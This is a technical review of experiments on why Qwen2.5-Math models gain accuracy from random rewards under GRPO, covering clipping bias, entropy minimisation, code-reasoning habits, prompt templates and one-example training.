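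Normalization probably doesn't push the updates in a consistent direction, because random advantages still average zero after it. Clipping is a more plausible source of such a push in GRPO. However, a rise on one seed and a fall on another looks more like chance than a steady push towards better answers. A drift towards likely outputs could also produce both results if early updates made different outputs likely in the two runs.

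Two differences may explain why the RLOO runs stayed flat while results varied widely after Shao and colleagues deleted the clip function from GRPO. RLOO's update has no ratio to magnify the push on tokens whose probabilities have already changed. According to Chen and colleagues, the RLOO comparison also used a learning rate of $1\times10^{-7}$, a fifth of the rate in the GRPO study, so a random walk would have moved the weights less far in the same number of updates.

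### A bandit with two equal arms

Oertell and colleagues also ran an experiment without a language model, using a two-armed bandit. In this problem, a program repeatedly chooses between two options, called arms, and receives a reward after each choice. They made the arms equally good on average and started from a policy that was more likely to choose one than the other. GRPO drifted towards the arm that the starting policy favoured, while REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method on which RLOO builds, showed no tendency to favour either arm.

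A small calculation from the GRPO formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the policy gives the arms probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Clipping blocks further increases in the rarer arm's probability once it passes 0.12 and further decreases once it drops below 0.08. If the policy's parameter is the log-odds of the two arms, it must move by 0.205 to bring the rarer arm to its upper limit and by 0.245 to bring it to its lower one. Random steps of equal size therefore cross the upper limit more often, and beyond it only downward updates take effect. Clipping on the likelier arm has little effect, because its upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, and the log-odds must move by 1.25 to bring it to its lower limit of 0.72.

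The bandit is the cleanest evidence that GRPO drifts in a particular direction under uninformative rewards, because it has no prompt, answer parser or pretraining data that could confound the result. The drift is in the direction that Shao and colleagues propose, but it doesn't affect performance because the arms are equally good.

### Repeated runs with the opposite result

To repeat the original experiment, Chen and colleagues used the same model, data, group size, clipping window and learning rate, and ran each setting several times. They told the model to put its final answer in a box, using the default prompt in verl, an open-source training package.

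Accuracy on MATH-500 often improved without clipping and could decline with it. This is nearly the reverse of the earlier pattern, and Chen and colleagues take it as evidence that clipping bias does not drive the gains.

They also found that clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. They give the usual rate for GRPO training as below 1%. They calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times larger than the correction from upper clipping. Neither figure rules out an effect from clipping. At a rate of 0.1%, a thousand-token answer still has one clipped token on average, and small changes in one direction can add up over many updates while larger random ones mostly cancel. However, the low rate makes a large and rapid effect harder to believe.

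If clipping drove the gains, a narrower clipping window should strengthen the effect because clipping would happen more often. Chen and colleagues tried $\varepsilon = 0.15$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, with six runs each. At both settings, some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones ended near 70% accuracy regardless of the window. Among the runs that improved, a narrower window tended to reduce the differences between seeds. When they used groups of 8 rollouts instead of 16, most runs improved but training was less stable.

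Harder training data removed most of the benefit, with or without clipping. When past AIME problems replaced DeepScaleR, clipped runs fluctuated over 20 passes through the data and gained little. Without clipping, some runs improved and others got worse. If clipping were the main cause of improvement, one would expect a clearer difference between the two settings here too, unless the model's favoured outputs on these problems are mostly wrong.

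Chen and colleagues also used random rewards without clipping to train R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning text written by DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but at around step 150 the gradients exploded and accuracy fell sharply. The same model also improved with clipping. A model can therefore gain from random rewards without clipping, though a longer run might still need clipping to prevent such a collapse.

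### Why the studies disagree

The table puts the experiments side by side. All rows concern Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with random rewards, except the last, which concerns R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

| Study | Training data and prompt | Algorithm | Runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | DeepScaleR, Qwen default prompt | GRPO with clipping | Several seeds | Consistent gains, about 21 points in the main run |
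| Shao and colleagues | Same | GRPO without the clip function | Several seeds | No average gain, wide variation, a few high scores |
| Shao and colleagues | Same | GRPO with one update per round | Several seeds | Steady, no meaningful gain |
| Oertell and colleagues | MATH, answers of up to 1,024 tokens | RLOO and REBEL | Averages over seeds | Flat |
| Oertell and colleagues | Same | PPO and GRPO | More than one seed | Large changes, up on one GRPO seed and down on another |
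| Chen and colleagues | DeepScaleR, verl default prompt | GRPO with clipping | Several; six at each narrower window | Mixed, with successful runs near 70% |
| Chen and colleagues | Same | GRPO without clipping | Six | Often improved |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepScaleR, verl default prompt | GRPO without clipping | One example | Up 11 points, then a collapse |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the difference in prompts. They write that the original study left out Qwen's usual instruction to box the final answer, but Shao and colleagues list that instruction as their default prompt. Shao and colleagues also note that the Qwen2.5-Math chat template inserts it automatically when a conversation has no system message. The prompts may still have differed in wording or position, but not in the way Chen and colleagues describe.

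A difference in prompts, even if real, would help explain the size of the gains more than it would help explain the reversal. Each group used the same prompt for its clipped and unclipped runs, so the prompt alone cannot favour one over the other. It does set the starting score, which limits how far a run can rise or fall. Shao and colleagues found that training with three different prompts, which gave scores of 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2% before training, led to similar final accuracy. A run that ends at 70% would gain about 21 points from the lowest of these starting scores and about 7 from the highest.

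Shao and colleagues' clipped run ended at 70.8% (the starting score plus the reported gain), and Chen and colleagues' successful runs ended near 70% at every clipping setting. The untrained model scored 68.8% when given a paragraph of meaningless Latin. These scores come from different set-ups, but their closeness suggests that random rewards mostly bring the model to a level it could already reach, and that it can get there in more than one way. If so, clipping may affect how reliably a run reaches that level more than it affects the level itself.

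The number of updates per round could explain why Shao and colleagues' runs with one update per round stayed flat while Chen and colleagues' unclipped runs changed. It doesn't explain the runs in which Shao and colleagues deleted the clip function, because those kept all eight updates. Chen and colleagues report a batch size of 128 but not the number of updates per round, which must be greater than one because they observed some clipping. Fewer updates per round would keep the ratios closer to 1, so clipping would occur less often, which might explain their low clipping rate.

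Chance differences between seeds could account for much of the rest, because six runs are few when outcomes vary this much. If an unclipped run were equally likely to rise or fall, at least five of six would rise about 11% of the time. Chen and colleagues say their unclipped runs often improved and their clipped runs sometimes declined, but they don't test whether chance could explain the difference.

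In a larger set of runs on another model, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained a partly pretrained version of OLMo-2-7B 16 times with random rewards on answers that an earlier version had written. Accuracy started at 13.5%. The best run reached 80.0%, but the average gain was 4.5 points. The best run accounts for 66.5 of the roughly 72 points gained across all 16, so the other fifteen gained about 0.4 points each on average (calculated from the published figures). The gains were less uneven when the model trained on its own answers, with an average of 13.7 points and a best final score of 57.0%. With this much variation between runs, an experiment with only two or three seeds could have led to very different conclusions.

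The choice of stopping point can also change a result. Unclipped training of R1-Distill-Llama-8B would show an 11-point gain if stopped at step 100, but a failure if stopped after step 150. Shao and colleagues report the score at the last step, averaged over ten steps, instead of choosing the best step. That score still depends on the length of the run, and their seed comparison stops at step 200 while the main runs continue to step 300 or beyond.

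Software differences are the hardest to assess. Shao and colleagues followed the evaluation defaults of the OpenRLHF training package, while Chen and colleagues used verl. Such packages can differ in how they extract answers or average the objective over tokens, and none of these studies compares the two with identical settings.

Oertell and colleagues' experiments differ the most from the others. Chen and colleagues list a limit of 1,024 tokens per rollout, a different training set, a lower learning rate and a batch size of 64 instead of 128. The token limit is a quarter of the model's 4,096-token window and would cut off long answers before they reach a conclusion, so a run could gain accuracy merely by learning to write shorter answers, or lose it by learning to write longer ones. These differences make the absolute changes hard to compare with those in the other studies. The contrast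 between RLOO and GRPO is more useful because it comes from a single study.

### What clipping appears to do

A run can improve without clipping. Unclipped runs often improved in Chen and colleagues' experiments and occasionally did in Shao and colleagues'. Clipping also doesn't guarantee improvement, since some clipped runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed to improve or got worse, and clipped training with random rewards did little for most Llama and OLMo models.

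The evidence that clipping stabilises training is stronger. Removing it made results vary widely between seeds in one study and was followed by a collapse in another. A narrower clipping window also made successful runs more alike. Clipping probably stabilises training only when there are several updates per round. Shao and colleagues' runs with a single update stayed steady without help from clipping, as the formula would suggest, because the ratios had no time to grow.

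Clipping also seems to push training towards outputs that the model already favours. If it only stabilised training, it would dampen movement equally in every direction. But the bandit drifted towards the likelier arm, and the language model gave its own tokens more probability when clipping was on. Without clipping, drift can sometimes reach the same outputs by chance. On this reading, both groups' observations can be right, and the remaining dispute is over how much clipping adds to the average gain.

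A direct test of that question would need only about 32 runs, 16 with clipping and 16 without, to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 10 points. This assumes, for illustration, that final scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points. Shao and colleagues report 24 hours per run, so one machine with eight A100 GPUs could finish all 32 in about a month.

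## Experiments that measure or force a fall in entropy

If lower entropy explains the gains from random rewards, accuracy should rise in runs where entropy falls and not in runs where entropy grows. Chen and colleagues tracked entropy while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with coin-toss rewards, which allows a direct test of this prediction. Other groups have deliberately lowered entropy without rewarding correct answers, to see how accuracy changes.

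### Entropy with and without clipping

In the DeepScaleR runs, entropy fell steadily throughout training with the usual clipping window and rose without clipping. Both results agree with the theorems about single updates. But accuracy on MATH-500 improved in some runs of each kind, so a fall in measured entropy can't be a necessary cause of the gain.

This conclusion holds only for entropy averaged over every token, because a model's wording can become more varied while its answers become less varied. Suppose a model gives two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and has one way of writing each. Its entropy over whole responses is 0.673. If training changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2 and gives the model four equally likely ways of writing each answer, entropy rises to 1.887. Accuracy also rises, from 60% to 80%, if the more likely answer is correct.

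The unclipped runs could have improved in this way. Chen and colleagues plot policy entropy but not the entropy of final answers. Sampling many answers to each question before and after training, and counting how often each answer appears, would show whether they did.

### Past AIME problems and confident mistakes

The runs on past AIME problems test the opposite claim, that a fall in entropy is enough to raise accuracy. Entropy fell again in the clipped runs, but accuracy improved little. Chen and colleagues point to one run that settled into a low-entropy policy and became less accurate. Without clipping, entropy rose on these problems too, and in one run accuracy rose with it.

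The runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards therefore include every combination of the two.

| | Accuracy rose | Accuracy stalled or fell |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy fell | Some clipped runs on DeepScaleR | Other clipped runs on DeepScaleR, and clipped runs on AIME problems |
| Entropy rose | Many unclipped runs on DeepScaleR, and some on AIME problems | Other unclipped runs on AIME problems |

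On problems this hard, the model's most likely answer is often wrong, and concentrating probability on it then makes a correct answer less likely. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer with probability 0.5, the right answer with 0.3 and another wrong answer with 0.2. If training squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, they become 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. Entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.85 nats, and the chance of a correct answer falls from 30% to 24%. Squaring and rescaling again lowers that chance to 11%.

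True rewards can reverse such a slide, because a single correct rollout in a group of 16 receives a large positive advantage. With coin-toss rewards, its average advantage is zero. Correct rollouts also become rarer as the model grows more confident in a wrong answer. Once the right answer has a probability of 1%, only about 15% of groups contain it.

This example explains lower accuracy on the training problems. If Chen and colleagues still measured accuracy on MATH-500, as in their main experiments, accuracy must also have fallen on easier questions. Coin-toss rewards don't depend on difficulty, so hard problems can affect training only through what the model writes when it attempts them. Those attempts probably contain more guesses and repetition, and training could make both more common on all problems. Chen and colleagues don't test this, but they do report steady early gains when stronger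 models trained on the same problems, which would fit either explanation.

### Adjusting the clipping limits

Park and colleagues controlled entropy by changing the clipping limits. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with random rewards on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They made 16 updates per round of sampling, twice as many as Shao and colleagues, so clipping could take effect more often.

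Tightening the lower clipping limit raised entropy, and tightening the upper limit lowered it. With both limits at their usual distance of 0.2, entropy fell, but a tighter lower limit could hold it level. Removing the upper limit and keeping the lower one at 0.2 made entropy rise. These results agree with the formula for the two limits.

Entropy also fell under equal limits in Llama and OLMo, but so slowly in OLMo that Park and colleagues narrowed that model's window to 0.1 on each side. In Qwen, entropy also fell when they biased the coin to 0.3 or 0.7, and when they drew rewards from a normal distribution.

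However, the first version of their paper reports accuracy only for runs with true rewards. The random-reward runs therefore show that the limits control entropy, but not that controlling entropy changes test scores. A more informative experiment would train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with coin-toss rewards and tighten the lower limit until entropy stayed level, while clipping still acted on the updates. If accuracy still rose by the usual amount, clipping could not be raising it by lowering entropy.

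With true rewards, entropy fell even after Park and colleagues removed the upper clipping limit and left the lower one at 0.2, the same settings that had raised entropy under random rewards. They attribute the difference to true rewards suppressing incorrect reasoning. They had to tighten the lower limit to 0.15 to keep entropy roughly level, and tightening it too far made entropy grow out of control.

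These settings produced very different entropy curves, but the average GSM8K score over eight attempts was about the same in all of them, for both Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct. The models with higher entropy solved more problems at least once in eight attempts. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and harder training problems, some settings that kept entropy higher improved both average accuracy and the share of problems solved within 32 attempts. So when the reward is informative, a model can become more accurate without losing as much entropy as it does under standard clipping.

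### Training on entropy alone

Random rewards lower entropy as a side effect of clipping. Entropy minimisation makes lower entropy the goal of training and uses no reward for correctness. In the version that Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, tested, the model writes responses to a prompt, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$L_{\text{EM}} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{t\in I} H_t, \qquad H_t = -\sum_v p_{t,v}\log p_{t,v}$$

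Here $I$ is the set of token positions in the generated text, and $p_{t,v}$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. A model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Differentiating the loss with respect to the logits shows what one small step does to each of them at a given position:

$$\Delta z_v \propto p_v\big(\log p_v + H\big)$$

Minimizing entropy raises a token's logit only if the token is less surprising than average for that position. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80, and the logits change in the proportions +0.31, −0.16 and −0.15. Each step makes the most likely token more likely and the others less likely. Random rewards, by contrast, produce updates that average zero before clipping. The entropy loss depends on the probabilities the model already assigns, and it can help if high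 probability correlates with correctness.

Gao and colleagues trained on a single prompt for ten steps, with batches of 64 responses. Their learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ was 40 times the rate in the random-reward runs of Shao and colleagues. They describe the prompt as unlabelled, but they chose it because the model solved it on some attempts and not others, and checking that requires an answer key. One selected problem asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. Its listed answer is 12.8, but the correct value is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7. The error can't have affected the training loss, which doesn't use the answer.

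The table gives their scores on MATH-500 and their averages over six tests of mathematics, logic and programming.

| Starting model | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after | Six-test average before | Six-test average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.0 | 78.8 | 29.2 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8 | 67.4 | 37.3 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.0 | 76.4 | 50.3 | 49.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0 | 42.6 | 32.0 | 33.1 |
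| SimpleRL-Zoo, already trained by reinforcement learning | 76.8 | 73.0 | 49.3 | 44.5 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained more on MATH-500 than it had with coin-toss rewards, and ended close to the 78.5% that Shao and colleagues reached with true labels. No other model gained nearly as much. Llama-3.1-8B lost 6.4 points on MATH-500 but gained 12.2 on a set of AMC problems. The model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning got worse on every test.

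The scores in the table probably overstate what a typical run would achieve, because Gao and colleagues report peak performance. They also preferred a sampling temperature of 0.5 during training partly because results varied more at that temperature, which made a high peak more likely. Average scores on four mathematics tests differed by up to a factor of two between seeds with identical settings. As an illustration, if the scores of 16 runs were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best run would be expected to beat the average of the 16 by about 9 points.

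The training curves are more informative because they average over 16 seeds. Accuracy peaked at around step 10 and then declined while the entropy loss continued to fall, which Gao and colleagues call overconfidence. Lower entropy is therefore not always better, even for the same model under the same intervention.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of lowering entropy. The first trains the model on its own unlabelled responses with a token-level entropy loss, much as Gao and colleagues did. The second uses reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for responses that have lower entropy. The third adjusts the logits during generation without changing the weights.

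Agarwal and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the reinforcement-learning version performed as well as or better than the same model trained with GRPO or RLOO on 60,000 labelled examples. Adjusting the logits also let a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model match or beat GPT-4o, an older commercial model, on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. The second result is especially useful here because the model's weights never changed, so it can't have learned anything from further training.

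Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, also used low entropy as a reward and found gains across several model families. They warn that the models with the largest gains, Qwen2.5-Math, started with scores at or near zero because they often fail to follow instructions. Some of their improvement may therefore come from giving answers in the expected format. Confidence correlated most strongly with accuracy in the last few tokens of a response, near the final answer. Averaging confidence over the whole response would weaken that correlation by including uncertainty about wording.

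A related method measures entropy over meanings, so that differently worded responses with the same answer count as one outcome. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used it to raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a group of mathematics tests from 33.7% to 51.6%. When each meaning corresponds to a final answer, lowering this entropy favours the most common answer, much like the majority-vote reward in Shao and colleagues' experiment. That reward carries information whenever the most common answer is right more often than the average sample.

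The most direct newer evidence from outside the Qwen family is in the ICML 2026 version of *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*. Gao and colleagues pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on data with the test problems removed, and they report substantial gains in mathematics, logic and coding after about ten steps on one prompt. Memorised test answers are unlikely to explain these gains. But the evidence comes from the same research group using the same method, and the small, mixed result for Llama-3.1-8B remains unexplained.

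### From correlation to cause

Entropy and accuracy can be correlated even if entropy has no effect on accuracy. Suppose a model chooses between two answers to a question, and training with true rewards raises its probability of giving the right one from 60% to 90%. Entropy falls from 0.673 to 0.325 because the model has learned the answer. Across many such runs, low entropy would predict high accuracy, but making a model more confident in some other way might not help it at all. The curve that Cui and colleagues fitted to training runs therefore doesn't show whether lowering entropy itself improves accuracy.

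If an experiment lowers entropy directly and uses no correctness reward, such a reward can't have caused both the fall in entropy and the rise in score. The gains from entropy minimisation show that some models can score higher after becoming more confident in their own outputs, but not that random rewards work in the same way. The higher scores may also depend on changes in output format or length that happen during the same training.

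Lowering the sampling temperature is a cleaner intervention because it makes the model more confident without changing how it ranks the tokens. Temperature divides the logits before the model converts them into probabilities, so a temperature of 0.5 squares each token's probability and rescales the results. Gao and colleagues found that models trained to minimise entropy did worse as the temperature at test time rose, whereas higher temperatures often helped models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Comparing the trained model with the untrained one at a low temperature would show how much of the gain comes from confidence alone.

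Raising entropy can apparently help too. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Yiping Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved by 27.4% on MATH-500 with an entropy term and no outcome reward. Gao and colleagues cite this as a forerunner of entropy minimisation. But entropy regularisation normally rewards higher entropy, and Tianle Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* describes the effect as maximisation. If pushing entropy in either direction can raise a Qwen2.5-Math model's score, the direction is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The model's low starting score under its default prompt may matter more, since many small changes might raise it.

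## Behaviour counts and interventions: code reasoning and self-reflection

Counting how often a habit appears in a model's answers before and after training shows whether it has become more common. Shao and colleagues counted code reasoning, and other groups counted self-reflection. As with entropy, the most useful experiments deliberately make the habit more or less common.

### What code reasoning looks like

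One MATH-500 problem is to find the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3) in simplest radical form. Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes the distance formula, writes a short Python program to evaluate it, and gives the program's output as 10.816653826391969. No interpreter ran the program, but every digit is correct. The model then simplifies $\sqrt{117}$ without code and gives the right answer, $3\sqrt{13}$.

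The model sometimes predicts the output of its code incorrectly. When asked for 999 in base six, it wrote a suitable program but predicted 4323 instead of 4343. It used a similar program for 1000 and got the right answer. When Shao and colleagues instead asked how to express 999 objects using only the digits 0 to 5, the model solved the problem in words, without code. They suspect that the model saw many code-assisted solutions in pretraining, and that it writes code when a question is worded like those examples.

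An answer counted as code reasoning if it contained the string "python". This rule also counts answers in which the code contributes little to the solution. In one published example, the model converts a point to polar coordinates in words, then writes a program to confirm the result.

The table gives the counts on MATH-500 before training. OLMo2-7B-SFT is a version of OLMo2-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions.

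| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

The June 2025 paper gives three different values for Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy without code: 28.0% in the main text, 35.0% in a table and 29% in an appendix. Only 28.0% fits the starting score, since $0.65 \times 60.9 + 0.35 \times 28.0 \approx 49.4$. The same calculation reproduces the other three models' starting scores from the table's figures, so the 35.0%, which is also the share of answers without code, is probably a slip.

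Qwen2.5-1.5B, OLMo2-7B and two Llama models never wrote code. Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote it in nearly every answer, but their answers with code were correct less often than those without. The comparison includes few answers without code, 39 of 500 for Qwen2.5-7B and 10 of 500 for OLMo2-7B-SFT (calculated from the percentages).

### How much of the gain comes from code

Under most of the rewards, code use in Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached about 90% within 15 steps. It rose more slowly under random rewards but eventually reached 95.6%. In the earlier clipping experiments, there was no such rise without clipping.

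If 90% of answers used code and the accuracy of each kind of answer stayed the same, the score would be

$$0.90 \times 60.9 + 0.10 \times 28.0 \approx 57.6$$

That is about 8 points above the start, but the model gained 21.4 points. Even if every answer used code, the score would reach only 60.9%. On this calculation, more frequent code explains at most about half of the gain.

Code has a larger role in Shao and colleagues' own breakdown. They grouped the 500 problems by whether the model used code before training and after 150 steps, then calculated each group's share of the net increase in correct answers. Averaged over the five rewards, problems where the model switched from words to code accounted for 58.3% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain and 78.7% of the 1.5B model's. For Qwen2.5-7B, 93.9% of the gain came from problems where the model switched from code to words.

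The figure averages 58.3% but differs greatly between rewards. The last two columns below are calculated from the percentages in the published diagrams and reproduce that average.

| Reward | Accuracy at step 150 | Answers with code | Share of gain from problems that switched to code |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 78.2% | 47% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 76.4% | 72% | 50% |
| Incorrect labels | 73.6% | 86% | 59% |
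| Format | 71.4% | 93% | 75% |
| Random | 65.0% | 82% | 82% |

The most accurate run used the least code. With true labels, code use rose at first, then fell below its starting level as answers in words improved. High accuracy therefore doesn't require code, even in this model.

In the run with random rewards, the four groups changed as follows.

| Before and after training | Problems | Correct before | Correct after |
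|---|---|---|---|
| Code, then code | 268 | 164 | 155 |
| Code, then words | 57 | 34 | 41 |
| Words, then code | 142 | 34 | 98 |
| Words, then words | 33 | 15 | 31 |

The breakdown and the simple calculation differ because the calculation assumes that a problem's chance of a correct answer depends only on whether the model uses code. If that were true, accuracy on the problems where the model switched to code would have risen from 28.0% to 60.9%, but it rose from 24% to 69%. Accuracy on the problems where the model used code both times started at 61% and fell slightly, so the switched problems seem to have been easier to solve with code than the ones where the model already used it.

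The breakdown has the opposite weakness, because it counts the whole improvement on the switched problems, including any part that would have happened without code. The 33 problems that stayed in words improved from 45% to 94%, so something other than code was also helping. Under random rewards and true labels, problems that stayed in words gained slightly more than those that switched to code, but under the other three rewards they gained 5 to 20 points less.

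By step 150, the random-reward run had gained 15.6 points. The simple calculation attributes 5.6 of them to code, and the breakdown attributes 12.8 to problems where the model switched to code. If switching caused the improvement on those problems, code accounts for between about a third and four-fifths of the gain.

We should not expect random rewards to rid a model of an unhelpful habit of writing code. *Mirage or Method?* (2025), a study of how reinforcement-learning results depend on the match between model and task, tested Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles. True rewards made the model write code less often, while random and format rewards had no significant effect.

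### Making the model write more or less code

Shao and colleagues forced models to begin each answer with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." With no training, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 49.4% to 64.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 36.2% to 60.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. In a blog post on the same project, the Spurious Rewards team instead describes adding the sentence to the user's prompt. The two methods differ slightly, because a model can ignore an instruction in the prompt, whereas a forced opening is already part of its answer.

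The same sentence lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 19.4 points and the scores of two Llama models by 21.6 and 28.6 points. The OLMo models lost 1 to 3 points. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 10 points, but from a starting score of only 3.0%. A fixed opening sentence therefore does not help by itself, and the benefit to the Qwen2.5-Math models is probably related to code.

The 15.0-point gain is also larger than the 11.5 points the simple calculation predicts for a model that always uses code. If accuracy stayed at 60.9% on the problems where Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote code, it must have risen to about 71% on the others. That is close to the 69% accuracy on problems where the model switched to code under random rewards, which makes it more plausible that switching caused much of the improvement on those problems.

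However, the paragraph of *lorem ipsum* raised the same model's score by 19.4 points without mentioning Python. Shao and colleagues report accuracy and the share of readable answers for that prompt, but not how often the model wrote code. If code use also rose, the two results would have a common explanation. If it didn't, the model can improve by a similar amount without writing more code.

A second intervention trained models with a reward of 1 for any response that contained "python" and 0 for any other. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in more than 99% of its answers after 20 steps. Both Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much as they had from the prompt, while other models improved little. The reward soon provides little training signal, because if each answer has a 99% chance of containing the word, about 85% of groups of 16 have identical rewards, and GRPO makes no update from them.

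A third set of experiments discouraged code. The researchers combined an existing reward with a ban on the word "python", so a response earned a 1 only if it met the original condition and contained no Python. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B depended on the original reward:

- With the format reward, the model no longer improved.
- With incorrect labels, it improved on MATH-500 as much as before, but less on the AMC and AIME problems.
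- With true labels, it still improved.

The result for incorrect labels is hard to explain if code is the main cause of the gain. Shao and colleagues suggest that the incorrect-label reward can also encourage other useful habits. OLMo2-7B-SFT got worse under the plain format and incorrect-label rewards, but gained 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively when those rewards excluded code.

None of these three results comes from random rewards. A coin-toss reward combined with a ban on code would no longer be random, because only answers without code could earn a 1. A cleaner test would keep the coin-toss reward and suppress code during generation, for example by blocking the tokens that open a Python block.

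Another habit is avoiding repetition. The Qwen2.5-Math models repeat themselves more than Llama and OLMo models do, but often not in answers with code. Shao and colleagues tried a reward that gave 0 to any answer in which a string appeared more than ten times and 1 to the rest. Training with this reward improved both Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 and AMC and did little for the others. Code may therefore help partly by keeping the model from repeating itself, rather than by making its calculations more accurate. Forcing the model to use code can't separate these effects, because it changes both.

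### The effect of a weak default prompt

Under the default prompt, about 63% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's readable answers were correct (calculated from the published figures). If training made every answer readable and the newly readable ones were correct at the same rate, the score would rise by 13 points with no improvement in mathematics.

With the *lorem ipsum* prompt, about 82% of the model's readable answers were correct, so the prompt must have changed how the model solved problems or which answers it completed, in addition to making answers readable.

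Before reinforcement learning, a model may score highest without a template, the fixed text placed around each question. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math models with different templates in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*.

| Text around the question | Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Template used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0.0% | 21.2% |
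| Qwen's own template | 50.6% | 33.0% |
| Four worked examples | 61.6% | 50.4% |
| None | 69.0% | 61.8% |

They suggest that Qwen's developers pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers. A bare question would then resemble the training text more than a question in a template would. This is a guess about unpublished training data, but it fits the finding that Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every question without a template.

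Liu and colleagues then trained the 1.5B model three times, with the R1 template, the Qwen template and no template. With a suitable set of questions, all three runs reached an average of about 40% on five tests. With Qwen's template, training on grade-school problems nearly doubled the average score on much harder tests. They conclude that the template damages an ability the model already has and that training restores it.

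The gain from coin-toss rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to less than 2 when measured from the 69.0% that Liu and colleagues got without a template. The two groups used different evaluation settings, so the smaller figure is only a rough guide. Training with true labels ended at 78.5%, clearly above any of the untrained scores. Random rewards may mostly help the model overcome a poor prompt, and writing more code would be only one way of doing that.

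### Training on one example

Training on a single problem also produces large gains with very little information. Yiping Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of one problem, sampling 1,024 answers to it at each step. Its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached after training on 1,209 problems.

One of their best examples was the sail problem that Gao and colleagues later used for entropy minimisation. The untrained model already solved most of it. In 128 attempts, it gave the accurate answer, 12.7 or 12.70, 57.8% of the time and the listed answer, 12.8, 6.3% of the time.

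When Wang and colleagues trained the model on a single problem, most of the problems they tried raised its MATH-500 score by 28 to 38 points, and training on one topic improved scores on others. The exceptions were a problem with a wrong label, which raised the score by 18 points, and one so difficult that the model almost never earned a reward, which raised it by 9. All these figures are for the checkpoint that scored best on MATH-500, so they are somewhat optimistic.

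Wang and colleagues also changed the answer that earned a reward on the sail problem.

| Rewarded answer | Best MATH-500 score |
|---|---|
| 12.8, the listed answer | 74.8% |
| 12.7, the accurate answer | 73.4% |
| 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gives | 57.0% |
| 929725, a wrong answer that it practically never gives | 64.4% |

When the rewarded answer is 929725, every response gets a 0, so the reward has no effect. The gain must come from the other terms in the training objective, especially the term that favours higher entropy. A run with those terms but no reward-based update scored almost the same, 65.4%. Rewarding the plausible wrong answer gave a lower score than giving no reward, but it still raised the score 21 points above the start.

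Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to fixing the form of the answers, both when the model trains on some single examples and when it trains on the full set of problems. They find that training on the sail problem brings some further gain. A model that starts out giving badly formed answers can improve a lot without learning any new mathematics. In one published example, the untrained model copies out a question about the roots of an equation, repeats the word "Highlight" several times and gives no answer. After 500 training steps, it works through the algebra.

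### Counting self-reflection

Self-reflection is harder to count than code because it has no fixed form. Wang and colleagues counted answers that contained "rethink", "recheck" or "recalculate". Liu and colleagues checked a keyword search against the judgement of a language model. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on a range of open models, adapted a framework from Gandhi and colleagues (2025) and had GPT-4o identify four behaviours:

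- backtracking, in which the model finds an error and changes its method
- verification of intermediate results
- dividing a problem into smaller steps
- working through all the possible cases

Only backtracking and verification are reflection in the ordinary sense. A keyword search can also miss a correction that uses none of the listed words, or count a statement that the model will recheck its work when no real check follows.

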